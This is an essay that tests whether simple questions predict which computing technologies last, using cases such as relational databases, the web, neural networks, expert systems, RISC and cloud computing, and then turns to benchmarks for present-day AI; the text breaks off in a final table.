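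Jürgen Schmidhuber's laboratory in Switzerland, which trained convolutional networks on GPUs, had already won a contest in recognizing traffic signs in 2011. Its system had half the error rate of the human participants and a third that of the next-best program. Schmidhuber complains in *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy"* that later accounts overlook this win. He has an obvious interest in the credit, but the earlier result does make 2012 look less sudden. ImageNet probably persuaded more people because its photographs were much more varied than traffic signs.

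### The hardware lottery

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) argues that an idea can succeed because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than the alternatives. The main example is neural networks. Researchers had most of the necessary methods by 1989, but training a network means multiplying large grids of numbers, and ordinary processors sat idle for much of the time while those numbers arrived from memory. Special machines of the 1980s, such as the Connection Machine and those of Japan's Fifth Generation project, suited the languages of rule-based AI instead. Companies and laboratories did design chips for neural networks, but too few people bought them to pay for improvements. Hooker calls the arrival of GPUs a "fluke" because their makers designed them for games.

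The 2005 experiment supports part of this argument. Steinkraus and colleagues ruled out using the GPU for support vector machines and several other methods because those methods needed to fetch too much from memory. The cheap card therefore helped neural networks but did little for their competitors.

But networks already had a slight lead on digits when everyone used ordinary processors, so hardware explains the timing of their success better than the reason for it. GPUs could not label photographs on their own. The fluke was also foreseeable, since three people described it seven years before the ImageNet result. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that researchers now do much the same, by anticipating new hardware and writing methods for it before it is widely available.

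Hooker admits that nobody can easily test how an idea would have done on different hardware. The concern is still reasonable, because success on one kind of hardware encourages companies to build more of it. Hooker cites capsule networks, a newer image-recognition design that runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same concern about language models, whose usual design, the transformer, may be crowding out alternatives that lack efficient hardware.

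### The seven questions in 2005

In 1995 Vladimir Vapnik, the leading advocate of support vector machines, bet Larry Jackel of Bell Labs that by 2005 nobody would be using large neural networks trained by backpropagation. Vapnik lost, because banks were still using them to read cheques.

| Question | Answer in 2005 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Do outsiders rely on it for real work? | Yes | Banks read cheques with it, and card issuers screened transactions |
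| Do its performance figures come from ordinary work? | Partly | The cheque figures did, but researchers mostly compared methods on small sets such as MNIST |
| Is it gaining on its rivals? | Apparently not | Researchers had moved to other methods, and the lead on digits was tiny |
| Does each further use cost less than the last? | Partly | The same training method served many tasks, but each needed labelled examples and skilled tuning |
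| Can users adopt it and keep what they have? | Yes | It ran on ordinary computers and fitted into existing cheque-reading equipment |
| Have independent groups built working versions? | Yes | AT&T, Microsoft and HNC all had |
| Do users pay for it, or sponsors? | Both | Banks bought products, while companies and public grants paid for research |

The third answer would have misled an observer the most, because it relied on researchers' preferences and on a test with too little data to separate the methods. The fourth made networks look like expert systems, which also needed fresh work for every subject. But collecting labelled examples turned out to be much easier to scale up than interviewing specialists, because people without special training could label photographs of everyday things.

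Even the favourable answers suggested only that banks would keep their cheque readers and fraud detectors. They gave no reason to expect networks to take over image recognition within a decade. The best clue was that the error rate fell as LeCun and colleagues added training data, but none of the seven questions covers this. It was still weak evidence in 2005, because it came from 60,000 handwritten digits, and supporters of many disappointing techniques have said that all they need is more data and a faster computer.

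## Two published lists of winners and losers, and how they aged

Butler Lampson's 1999 list of what had and had not worked in computer systems research did not include neural networks. He presented it in the talk in which he explained why specialists had not invented the web. He judged 23 ideas, answering "yes" for nine, "maybe" for five and "no (not yet?)" for nine.

The programmer Dan Luu reviewed the list in 2015 but left out two entries, "interfaces and specifications" and "persistent objects", the idea behind object databases.

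| Idea | What it means | Lampson, 1999 | Luu, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine established ideas | Relational databases, the web, graphical screens and others | Yes | Yes |
| Garbage collection | Freeing memory automatically when a program no longer needs it | Maybe | Yes |
| Reuse | Building programs from existing parts | Maybe | Yes |
| Parallelism | Dividing a task among processors | Maybe | Maybe |
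| RISC | Processors with simple instructions | Maybe | No |
| Capabilities | Letting a program use only specific things, such as one file | No | Yes |
| Remote procedure calls | Running part of a program on another computer | No | Yes |
| Distributed computing | Making many networked computers work as one system | No | Yes |
| Functional programming | Building programs from functions that do not alter stored data | No | Maybe |
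| Formal methods | Proving that a program or chip meets its specification | No | Maybe |
| Security | Keeping attackers out | No | Maybe |
| Fancy type systems | Elaborate rules that catch errors before a program runs | No | No |
| Software engineering | Research on how to organize programming | No | No |

Every yes was still a yes, eight other ideas had moved up, and one had moved down. (Luu's text counts seven upgrades because it predates Luu's correction to the verdict on capabilities.) The yeses were safe predictions, since most of these ideas had been in everyday use for years and much software depended on them. The noes were much less reliable, as six of the eight moved up within 16 years, three of them to yes.

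Some of the verdicts may have changed because a different person was judging. Lampson revised the list in *Gold and Fool's Gold* (2006) and changed only one verdict, RISC, from maybe to no. Luu changed nine, but was unsure what Lampson had meant by reuse and admitted a fondness for one of the ideas behind functional programming.

Leaving out neural networks was a bigger mistake than any of the verdicts. Luu points out that in 1999 they did not seem worth listing even as a "no". In his talk, Lampson named speech and object recognition as a future challenge, but he did not foresee that neural networks would largely solve it.

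Parallelism stayed at "maybe" because most programmers still could not use it well. Luu reports that in 2009 Lampson recommended confining all the parallelism to a small part of a program and having an expert write that part. Neural networks have since made this arrangement common. A few specialists write the GPU code that multiplies large grids of numbers, and other programmers use it without having to divide up the work themselves, which transputer programmers had to do.

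### RISC, the one downgrade

RISC stands for "reduced instruction set computer". A RISC processor has simple instructions, usually all the same length, and does arithmetic only on numbers already in its registers. Intel's x86 processors also have more complicated instructions, which can fetch a number from memory, change it and put it back. Adding 5 to a counter in memory looks roughly like this:

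```
x86:   ADD   [count], 5

RISC:  LOAD  r1, count
       ADD   r1, r1, 5
       STORE r1, count
```

The RISC version needs three instructions instead of one, but a processor can run simple instructions faster. Suppose an x86 program runs 1 million instructions at an average of 4 clock cycles each, for a total of 4 million cycles. If the RISC version runs 1.5 million instructions at 1.5 cycles each, it takes 2.25 million cycles. At the same clock frequency, the RISC chip is about 1.8 times as fast.

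In the 1980s, Luu explains, a complete high-performance RISC processor fit on one chip, while an x86 equivalent did not. This advantage shrank as chips gained transistors. If complicated instructions require an extra 500,000 transistors, they take up half of a 1-million-transistor chip but only 1% of a 50-million-transistor chip. Intel then had room for circuits that translated x86 instructions into simpler ones inside the processor.

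Digital's Alpha, a RISC processor, quickly lost its speed advantage over Intel's chips. It was once about twice as fast, so Digital began writing software to translate x86 programs for it, expecting them to run much faster on an Alpha than the originals did on Intel's processors. In 1995, Intel released the Pentium Pro, which beat every other workstation chip at whole-number arithmetic. By the time Digital finished its translation software, translated programs were barely faster than the originals on Intel's chips at floating-point work and substantially slower at whole-number work.

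Lampson gave RISC a no in 2006, the year Apple began selling Macs with Intel processors in place of PowerPC, a RISC design. Luu agreed in 2015, arguing that RISC chips survived mainly where profits were too small to interest Intel and predicting that the British company ARM's newest instruction set would stay "hopeless" for years.

In 2026 the verdict on RISC should be yes. ARM, a RISC instruction set, runs on nearly all new smartphones. Apple began moving its Macs to ARM in 2020, and that year a Japanese supercomputer with ARM processors became the fastest in the world. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all design ARM chips for their data centres. RISC has not replaced x86, which still runs most Windows computers and many servers, but it is no longer confined to cheap devices.

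It is less clear that simple instructions were the reason. Luu thought the real threat to Intel was ARM's business model of licensing designs for other companies to build into their own chips. Luu had also worked for a company that built decoding circuits for both ARM and x86 instructions, and the ARM circuit was larger and more complex. Smartphones also gave ARM a market where customers had no x86 programs to lose.

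The verdict on formal methods has changed less, and Luu's "maybe" is still fair in 2026. It was based on a few successes, such as chip designers' use of model checking, which examines every state a design can reach, and a Microsoft tool that verifies drivers. Amazon now uses formal methods to check the design of cloud services, and the Firefox browser includes encryption code that has been proved correct. But most programmers never write a proof, largely because it takes so much work. The 2009 proof of seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years for fewer than 10,000 lines of code. AI systems can now write computer-checked proofs, which could remove much of that work.

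### Bray's fourteen technologies

Lampson gave verdicts without trying to explain them. Tim Bray, a software developer who helped design the data format XML, wanted to find out which early facts predicted success. In a series of essays, Bray (2004) scored seven winners and seven losers from 0 to 10 on each of nine possible predictors.

The predictor that did best was the "80/20 point", where a technology gives 80% of the benefit for 20% of the effort. Bray gave these scores:

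| Winner | Score | Loser | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relational databases and SQL | 8 | Object databases | 3 |
| The Unix operating system and the C language | 8 | Fourth-generation languages | 2 |
| Open-source software | 8 | AI | 2 |
| The personal computer | 10 | VRML, a format for three-dimensional web pages | 0 |
| The web | 10 | Interactive television | 2 |
| Java, a programming language | 7 | Ada, the American military's language | 0 |
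| XML | 8 | SGML, XML's more complicated predecessor | 0 |

The winners average 8.4 and the losers 1.3. Most of the other predictors separated the two groups much less clearly.

| Predictor | Winners' average | Losers' average |
|---|---|---|
| 80/20 point | 8.4 | 1.3 |
| Happy programmers | 7.1 | 2.9 |
| Good implementations (without databases, XML and SGML) | 6.6 | 2.4 |
| Technical elegance | 6.4 | 4.4 |
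| Management approval | 4.4 | 4.1 |
| Standardization | 4.3 | 4.4 |
| Investor support | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Compelling idea | 4.0 | 6.6 |

Bray was surprised that investors did so poorly, because he had expected people with money at stake to watch technology closely. Investors had been most enthusiastic about the web and AI, which both scored 10, and had ignored open-source software. Bray found that managers did no better, since they loved fourth-generation languages and paid no attention to Unix until about 1990.

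Good early implementations helped, but Bray called them only a weak predictor. For example, Java's first version was dreadful, while Ada's was nearly ready for use. For elegance, Bray rated AI as highly as relational databases and gave the original IBM personal computer a zero.

If anything, technologies with a compelling idea behind them were more likely to fail. In *TPSM Meme*, Bray gave the highest scores to ideas that fit in a newspaper headline, such as computers with human judgement. The web scored only 6 because people had to try it before they saw the point.

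### Scores given after the result

The 80/20 scores are too tidy to be luck. Every winner scored at least 7 and no loser scored more than 3. The number of ways to choose seven technologies out of fourteen is

$$\binom{14}{7} = 3{,}432$$

so a random ranking would put all seven winners on top once in 3,432 tries. Even with nine predictors to choose from, the chance that at least one would do so is no more than about 1 in 380.

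Hindsight is a much better explanation than luck. Bray knew which technologies had won before scoring them, and Fischhoff's students showed how strongly knowing an outcome changes which facts seem important. Bray admitted making up the numbers "entirely subjectively", from experience that included helping design XML, contributing to VRML and working with SGML. Nobody else scored the same technologies independently.

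The 80/20 test leaves a lot of room for judgement, as fourth-generation languages show. These languages followed machine code, assembly language and languages such as C, and let people describe the output they wanted without spelling out each step. A manager might ask for all unpaid orders above $1,000, sorted by customer, and get a report. Sellers promised that software could be made without programmers. But Bray recalls that people could write 90% of an application very quickly and could not finish the last 10% at all.

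That sounds like most of the benefit for little of the work, yet Bray gave these languages a 2. If they had succeeded, he could have used the same fact to justify an 8. The web could not do everything either, since its links broke, but Bray considered this a wise omission and gave it a 10. People often classify SQL, one of Bray's winners, as a fourth-generation language, so it arguably belongs to one of his losing categories.

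In a later post, CommerceNet, an organization that promoted electronic commerce, objected that scores for management and investor support depend on when someone measures them. Managers tend to approve of a technology once it is succeeding, so their approval may be a result of success as much as a predictor of it.

Unlike Bray's scores, CommerceNet's post also applied the matrix to a technology whose future was still open. Microformats were small labels that authors could add to ordinary web pages so that programs could recognize a name or a date. The post's writer, who supported them, gave them 7 for the 80/20 point and about 1 for management and investor support. Some websites still use microformats, but in 2011 Google, Microsoft and Yahoo backed another system, schema.org, which became much more common. Under Bray's rule, a 7 should have meant a winner, so this result counts slightly against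 the rule, although a neutral judge might have given a lower score.

XML's later history fits the rule better. Programs on the web now mostly exchange data in JSON, a simpler format that does less. But nobody scored JSON before it caught on, so this may be hindsight again.

### AI and television among the losers

Bray asked whether people were using each supposed loser and whether anyone had made serious money from it. Bray's answer for AI was that "the world didn't get noticeably changed". Bray mainly meant the AI boom of the 1980s, with its Prolog programs and fear of Japan. In 2004, banks were already using neural networks to read cheques and detect card fraud, but few people called that AI.

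The verdict was right about the companies and techniques Bray remembered, but wrong as a judgement on whether computers would ever do such work. A technique Bray did not mention later succeeded at much of that work.

Interactive television was mostly an attempt to sell films on demand. Bray remembered an arrogant presentation by Oracle about equipment that could send out thousands of films at once. Bray said interactive television failed because people wanted more interaction and seemed to like going to video stores, and because streaming on a large scale cost too much. The cost problem was temporary, since computing and network capacity got cheaper every year. Netflix began streaming films over the internet in 2007, and most video stores later closed, so people were evidently less fond of them than they had seemed.

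The essayist Gwern makes a similar point in *Timing Technology* about Pets.com, which went out of business in the dot-com crash. Its investors correctly predicted that Americans would buy dog food online, but they misjudged when this would happen and which company would profit. Amazon now sells thousands of varieties.

A verdict of failure is therefore more useful if it includes the obstacle. If the objection to streaming is that it costs too much, an observer knows to check the price again in five years. The objection that fourth-generation languages cannot finish the last 10% does not depend on the price of hardware, and cheaper computers did not save those products. But a falling cost does not guarantee a comeback. VRML did not return even after three-dimensional graphics became very cheap.

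### How many technologies follow the hype cycle?

Gartner, an American research firm, has published its "hype cycle" charts since 1995. In the cycle, a technology is expected to climb to a "peak of inflated expectations", fall into a "trough of disillusionment" and then rise slowly to a plateau of ordinary use. Gartner says this commonly takes three to five years, but concedes that some technologies "fall off along the way".

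Michael Mullany, an investor, reviewed the old hype cycle charts after failing to find anyone who had checked them. In *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (Machine Learning Times, 2016), he notes that speech recognition looked almost ready on the first chart but took decades longer to mature. According to Source Code Capital's *Pitfalls in Technological Predictions*, he studied more than 200 technologies from the charts for 2000 to 2016. About 50 appeared for only one year, and just four went through the whole cycle.

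The Economist extended this work in *Artificial intelligence is losing hype*, a 2024 article in its Free exchange column. It estimated that perhaps a fifth of technologies complete the cycle and that six in ten of those that fall into the trough never come back. If the four in ten that recover make up that fifth, about half of all technologies fall into the trough.

Four out of 200 is 2%, a tenth of The Economist's estimate, so the result depends on how strictly someone applies the categories. The two studies also disagree about individual technologies. Mullany's four include cloud computing and 3D printing, but The Economist says cloud computing rose without a bust and gives home 3D printers as an example of a technology that has not recovered.

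Part of the difficulty is that the charts record Gartner's opinions. In *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, Steinert and Leifer (2010) examined how Gartner treated 46 energy technologies and checked three of them, including solar panels, against counts of news articles and internet searches. They strongly criticized the method and recommended giving it a mathematical basis. *Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) still found few systematic tests of the model.

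These studies support one modest conclusion, that neither a boom nor a bust shows whether a technology will last. By The Economist's figures, a technology in the trough has about a four in ten chance of recovering. But that is an average for technologies prominent enough for Gartner to chart, and the curve doesn't help predict which ones will recover.

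## What separated the lasting technologies from the rest

The seven questions separate the lasting technologies from the rest better than Gartner's curve does, at least in the seven cases they came from. In the table, "mixed" covers every qualified or uncertain answer, such as "partly", "beginning to" and "unclear". In the "Users pay" column, "no" means sponsors paid for all or most of the work.

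| Technology and judgement date | Real use | Figures from ordinary work | Gaining on rivals | Each use costs less | Users keep what they have | Independent versions | Users pay | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relational databases, 1979 | Mixed | Mixed | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Lasted |
| The web, 1993 | Mixed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Lasted |
| Neural networks, 2005 | Yes | Mixed | No | Mixed | Yes | Yes | Mixed | Lasted |
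| Expert systems, 1986 | Yes | Mixed | Mixed | No | Mixed | Yes | Mixed | Faded |
| Fifth Generation, 1985 | No | No | Mixed | Mixed | No | Mixed | No | Faded |
| The transputer, 1987 | Mixed | No | Yes | Mixed | No | No | Mixed | Faded |
| VLIW and Itanium, 1999 | Mixed | No | No | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | No | Faded |

An observer who predicted that everything would fade would get four of the seven right. A question is useful only if it beats that.

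### The questions one at a time

Predicting success from real use by outsiders gives the right answer in four cases, no better than predicting failure every time. Expert systems had one of the strongest records of use at their judgement date, while relational databases and the web were only beginning to attract outside users. Heavy use shows that a technology is worth having for somebody, but it doesn't show that many others will need it. Digital used expert systems for an unusually expensive problem that few other companies shared.

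Asking whether a technology's performance figures came from real work correctly separates lasting technologies from faded ones in six cases, if a mixed answer counts as a pass. Among those that faded, the Fifth Generation project relied on list reversal, the transputer on small test programs, and Itanium on simulations. Expert systems are an exception because they faded even though XCON's figures came from customers' orders. The question may work partly because a maker with satisfied customers has real results to quote.

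Whether a technology was gaining on its rivals correctly predicts whether it lasted in five cases. Relational databases were slow in 1979, but they were getting faster, which mattered more. The transputer and neural networks are exceptions. The transputer had just overtaken Intel's chip in 1987, but it faded because Inmos could not produce its successor in time. Neural networks seemed to have stalled in 2005, yet they lasted.

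Predicting that a technology will last only if each further use clearly costs less than the one before also gives six correct answers. The prediction is wrong for neural networks because in 2005 they still needed labelled examples and skilled tuning for each new task, so they get the same rating as the transputer and Itanium.

Whether a technology let users keep what they already had also separates the lasting technologies from the rest in six cases. Relational databases are the exception. They lasted even though they could not run customers' old programs, because customers bought them for new work. A new technology can sometimes last without being compatible with existing systems if customers adopt it for new work.

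Across six cases, the technologies that lasted were the ones that people other than their inventors had also built working versions of, with the exception of expert systems. These faded even though several companies had built good ones. Those companies' success showed that the technique worked without its inventors, but not that most companies could afford the upkeep.

Who paid for a technology is the worst predictor of whether it lasted, correct in three cases. Sponsors paid for most of the early work on relational databases and the web, which lasted, while customers were buying transputers and expert systems, which faded.

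If a yes counts as one point and a mixed answer as half a point, the web scores 5.5 and neural networks score 4.5. Relational databases and expert systems tie at 4, and the other three technologies score 2.5 or less. Expert systems would outscore relational databases if their success on some tasks counted as a full yes to the question of whether they gained on rivals.

No single question sorts all seven cases, but three pairs of questions do. They predict that a technology will last if:

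- **Versions rule:** independent groups have built it, and the answer on falling costs is not a clear no.
- **Figures rule:** its figures come at least partly from ordinary work, and the answer on falling costs is not a clear no.
- **Savings rule:** each further use clearly costs less than the last, or users can clearly keep what they have.

These rules can fail if a technology is scored differently. Multiflow, Cydrome and a Soviet group had all built VLIW machines, so a reasonable person could score VLIW as having independent versions. The versions rule would then wrongly predict that Itanium would last.

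### Hype, expert opinion and money

Expert systems, the Fifth Generation project and Itanium attracted far more excitement at their judgement dates than the three technologies that lasted. Phillips reports that forecasts made in 1986 put the 1990 AI market at $2 billion to $12 billion. Actual revenue was about $400 million, a fifth of the lowest forecast.

Neither spending nor expert opinion was a good guide to which technologies would last. Itanium had cost an estimated $5 billion by 2002, while the team that built System R had fewer than twenty people at any one time. Specialists rejected the paper on the web and moved away from neural networks, but rival computer makers committed to Itanium before they had a chip to test.

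Anyone who treated hype, money or expert support as a good sign would therefore have got most of these cases wrong. This pattern probably comes from the choice of cases. People remember technologies that surprised them, so a list of famous cases tends to include promoted technologies that faded and neglected ones that lasted. Treating hype, money or expert support as bad signs would work well on this sample, but for that reason it may not work on others.

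The reversed rule also depends on when promotion is judged. By 1999 the web was one of the most heavily promoted technologies in the world, and it lasted. On Tim Bray's wider list, investors had supported winners and losers almost equally.

### Three technologies outside the sample

The questions were not based on Lisp machines, cloud computing or public blockchains, so these technologies provide a fairer test. The test is still not blind, because the outcomes for Lisp machines and cloud computing are well known.

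| Technology and judgement date | Real use | Figures from ordinary work | Gaining on rivals | Each use costs less | Users keep what they have | Independent versions | Users pay | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lisp machines, 1986 | Mixed | No | No | Mixed | No | Yes | Mixed | Faded |
| Cloud computing, early 2009 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Lasted |
| Public blockchains, January 2018 | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | No | No | Yes | Mixed | Contested |

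Many early expert-system products needed Lisp machines, special computers for running Lisp. Phillips puts the market at $200 million in 1986, with 58% going to Symbolics. Xerox sold a machine based on its own research. *Symbolics, Inc*, by Graylin, Kjolaas and colleagues, reproduces one published argument for the original design, which compared a tiny program for computing factorials that took 160 bits on the Lisp machine and 576 on an older computer. Weinreb, a Symbolics founder, says in *Rebuttal to Stallman's Story About The Formation of Symbolics and LMI* that only one outside firm ever built a product solely for Symbolics machines. Meanwhile, cheaper workstations could run a growing range of other software. Symbolics' product revenue fell from $101.6 million in its 1986 financial year to $55.6 million in 1988.

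The figures and savings rules correctly predict that Lisp machines would fade. The versions rule fails because Xerox had an independent version. The answer on costs was mixed, since one machine could run any number of programs but each new user needed another.

Cloud computing means renting processors or storage in another company's data centre and paying by use. *Above the Clouds* (Armbrust, Fox and colleagues, 2009) reported that very large data centres paid a fifth to a seventh as much as medium-sized ones for network capacity, storage and administration. Amazon, which had a competitor in Google, rented out processors at 10 cents an hour, and customers could run nearly all their existing software on them. The figures in AWS's *Amazon S3* come from the seller, but they measure actual use. The number of data objects in Amazon's storage service grew from 14 billion at the end of 2007 to 40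 billion a year later.

All three rules correctly predict that the cloud would last, despite the hype and scorn it attracted. In September 2008 Richard Stallman, a campaigner for free software, called it "a marketing hype campaign", and Larry Ellison of Oracle complained that the term covered everything his company already did. A month later, in AWS's *Amazon Web Services Lowers Pricing for Amazon S3* (2008), an Oracle executive was promoting backups to Amazon's cloud. Amazon's cloud sales reached $46 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 39.3% in a year, according to D'Innocenzio's *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (2026). Rented computing would have looked like a failure if judged earlier. Armbrust and colleagues note that Intel had tried it in 2000 and 2001, but customers had to negotiate a contract and commit for longer than an hour, and the service failed.

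A public blockchain is a shared record of transactions that anyone can help maintain and no single company controls. Bitcoin, the best known, began in 2009, and by January 2018 other programmers had built many more, including Ethereum. But Bitcoin could handle only about seven transactions a second, so users had to outbid one another on fees to get their transactions recorded. The average fee rose from well under $1 in late 2016 to more than $50 at its peak in December 2017. In January 2018 the payments company Stripe announced that it would stop accepting Bitcoin, citing slow confirmation and high fees.

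All three rules imply that public blockchains should have faded, because extra use made each transaction more expensive. People disagree about whether they have. Few shoppers pay with Bitcoin, but many people hold it as an investment, and in 2024 American regulators approved funds that own it. People also move large sums in stablecoins, digital tokens meant to keep the value of a currency such as the dollar. If holding and trading assets counts as ordinary work, the rules were wrong about blockchains.

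### Was it merit?

Gabriel, in *Models of Software Acceptance*, lists the belief that the best technology wins among common misconceptions. One of his examples is Netscape's web browser, which displayed text and pictures crudely over an unreliable network but still reached 38 million copies, compared with 30 million for Microsoft's spreadsheet, Excel. Gabriel's view of which technologies were better is not neutral, because he was one of the main designers of a standard version of Lisp, and several of the products he lists as superior but unsuccessful are Lisp products.

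Merit explains the success of relational databases well, because data independence saved work whenever the storage changed. It also helps explain Itanium's poor start. It doesn't explain the transputer's decline well, since the T800 outperformed Intel's chips in 1987. Nor does it explain the web's success, unless "merit" includes being easy to join, which would stretch the word to mean little more than whatever makes people adopt a technology.

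### Arthur's theory of lock-in

The economist Brian Arthur gave chance a much larger role. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), he imagines an island where everyone gets a car at about the same time and nobody prefers either side of the road. People drive on both sides at first. Then one side gets more drivers, perhaps because a dog runs into the road, and everyone else is better off joining them. The result is lock-in, where the choice is very hard to reverse even if the other side would have been better.

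Puffert, in *Path Dependence*, gives a numerical version of the model. Some buyers prefer technology A and others prefer B, but both become more valuable as more people adopt them. If $n_A$ people have already adopted A and $n_B$ have adopted B, a buyer who prefers A gets these payoffs:

$$\text{A} = 10 + 0.1\,n_A \qquad \text{B} = 8 + 0.1\,n_B$$

For buyers who prefer B, the 10 and the 8 are reversed. Once B leads by more than 20 adopters, even buyers who prefer A choose B, so B's lead can only grow. If the two kinds of buyer are equally common and arrive in random order, the lead rises and falls like a running count of heads minus tails. It takes an average of 441 buyers (21²) for one technology to lead by 21, and the two are equally likely to win.

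The winner can also be the worse technology. In Puffert's other example, A is worth 10 to its first adopter and gains 0.1 with each adoption, while B starts at 4 and gains 0.3. The first adopter chooses A, which makes A more attractive to the next, so nobody adopts B. After 90 adoptions A is worth 19, but B would have been worth 31 after the same number.

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, two economists critical of the theory of lock-in, argued that the owner of a potentially better technology could sell it below cost at first and make the money back later. Puffert replies that this requires somebody to know how good the technology will become, which is often impossible when it is new. The QWERTY keyboard is the best-known supposed example of lock-in, but Liebowitz and Margolis cited studies that gave its rival, the Dvorak keyboard, an advantage of at most 2% to 6%.

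Of the seven cases, Itanium fits the lock-in explanation best, because customers had two decades of x86 programs to lose. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) adds that expectations can strengthen lock-in. Computer makers gave up their own chips because they expected Itanium to win, but too few customers followed them.

The web is harder for the theory to explain. Gopher carried more than four times as much traffic in June 1993, and the simple model suggests that it should have pulled further ahead. But web browsers could read Gopher menus, so a web user benefited from both systems. If B is the web and A is Gopher, a buyer who prefers Gopher now gets this payoff from the web:

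$$\text{B} = 8 + 0.1\,(n_A + n_B)$$

The web's payoff exceeds Gopher's once the web has more than 20 users, however many Gopher has. A big lead therefore protects a technology much less against a rival that can use everything the leader has built. AMD's 64-bit chips had the same advantage as the web, because they ran old x86 programs at full speed.

### Missing parts and bad management

Some technologies can't succeed until other things they depend on are available. Neural networks are the clearest case. They needed large labelled datasets and cheap parallel chips, which is also a main point of the hardware-lottery argument. Cloud computing needed enormous data centres, which Amazon, Google and others were already building for their own websites. The video recorder had a longer wait, according to Gabriel's slides. Ampex charged about $50,000 for its early models in 1956, and Japanese companies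 that set out to make one for $500 took 20 years to do it.

This explanation is easy to abuse, because supporters of any failed technology can name something it lacked. It is more convincing if the missing part later arrives and the technology then succeeds, as neural networks did. The transputer fails that test, because Inmos added compilers for familiar languages and its customers left anyway.

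Poor management is another common explanation for Symbolics's failure. Graylin and colleagues found that people at Symbolics could not agree whether it was an AI company, a workstation company or a software company. The company also designed almost everything itself, from chips to email software. But Phillips reports that its competitors' Lisp businesses failed too. Lisp Machines Inc. filed for bankruptcy in 1987, Xerox closed its Lisp business in 1989, and Texas Instruments dropped its Lisp machines in 1991, all before Symbolics filed for bankruptcy in 1993. Bad management alone probably does not explain all four failures.

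Management explains the fate of a company better than the fate of a technology. This explanation is strongest for expert systems, because companies abandoned many that worked. Management also contributed to the transputer's decline, but Thinking Machines had different managers and faced the same pressure from commodity processors.

### What seven chosen cases cannot show

It sounds impressive that three simple rules sort all seven technologies, but a rule of this kind is fairly easy to find by luck. There are

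$$\binom{7}{3} = 35$$

ways to choose which three of the seven technologies lasted. Consider every rule that uses one or two of the questions, sets a pass mark of "yes" or "at least mixed" on each, and requires a technology to pass either one or both. With the marks in the table, such rules can perfectly sort 6 of the 35 possible sets of outcomes. If the marks had nothing to do with success, there would still be about a one in six chance of finding a perfect rule.

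That calculation is generous because it treats the questions and marks as if they were fixed before anyone knew the outcomes. Each question's accuracy is also very uncertain. Even in a random sample, six correct answers out of seven would give a 95% confidence interval of 42% to more than 99%.

The seven cases are also not independent, so they provide less evidence than seven unrelated cases would. Expert systems and the Fifth Generation project belonged to the same AI boom, and improvements in ordinary processors hurt the Fifth Generation's machines, the transputer and Itanium.

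Leaving failed companies out of a study can greatly change its result. Gabriel's slides quote The Economist on a study by Gerard Tellis and Peter Golder of whether the first company in a market usually ends up leading it. An earlier study had found that about 70% of market leaders were pioneers, but such studies surveyed surviving companies. Tellis and Golder used reports from the time to examine 50 markets, and found that only 11% had a true pioneer as their current leader and almost half of the pioneers had failed. Procter & Gamble, for example, boasted of creating the American market for disposable nappies, but another brand had appeared 25 years earlier.

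Researchers could test the seven questions in a similar way. They would start with lists written at the time, such as trade magazines' annual previews of new technologies, and draw names at random. People who did not know what had become of each technology would answer the questions using only documents from the period. Others would judge the outcomes, using a definition of success fixed in advance. To estimate the questions' success rate to within about 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, the researchers would need roughly

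$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{0.1^2} \approx 96$$

technologies. They would find it hard to keep markers from recognizing famous ones such as the web. The only complete protection against hindsight is to record the answers for technologies whose fate nobody yet knows, which means waiting a decade or more for the result.

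## Present-day AI: performance, reliability and cost

Nobody yet knows how present-day AI will turn out, so hindsight cannot distort assessments of it. But a prediction that "AI will fade" could refer to a technique, the companies that sell it, or a much older aim.

The main technique in present-day AI is the large trained model, a neural network with billions of weights or more. Developers train it to predict text, then improve it by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour led to a good result. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to these models, and any of these companies could fail while others kept using the technique. The aim of building intelligent machines has already outlasted expert systems and the Fifth Generation project, so it is less likely to disappear than either the technique or the companies.

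A technology counts as lasting if people still use its direct descendants, so a switch to a better kind of neural network would not mean the technique had faded. The technique would fade if people stopped using large trained models outside a few niches, or if something quite different replaced them. Four of the seven questions test the technique itself: its performance figures, its rivals, the cost of each further use, and independent versions.

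### Tests based on real jobs

AI developers measure progress with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method. Benchmarks become less useful over time. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects, was for a time the standard test of programming ability. A model solves a problem if its change to the code passes the project's automatic tests. In February 2026 OpenAI said that the benchmark had lost its value, according to Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). Models had seen some of the problems in training, so a high score could reflect memory, and many of the tests OpenAI checked rejected correct solutions.

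Newer benchmarks are closer to paid work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents, which are models that can use software and carry out many steps by themselves, on real freelance projects. People judged whether each result was at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025 the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, and about 21% for two other recent models.

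In October 2026, the coding company Cognition launched FrontierCode 2.0, a benchmark that measures whether the person responsible for a project's code would accept an AI-written change. This is a stricter standard than passing automated tests, because a change can work and still be clumsy or hard to maintain. Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In March 2025, the best model's time horizon was about an hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that public models reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, with the horizon doubling about every 3.6 months.

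| Benchmark | What counts as success | Latest result | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Automatic tests pass | No longer informative | Whether the code is easy to maintain |
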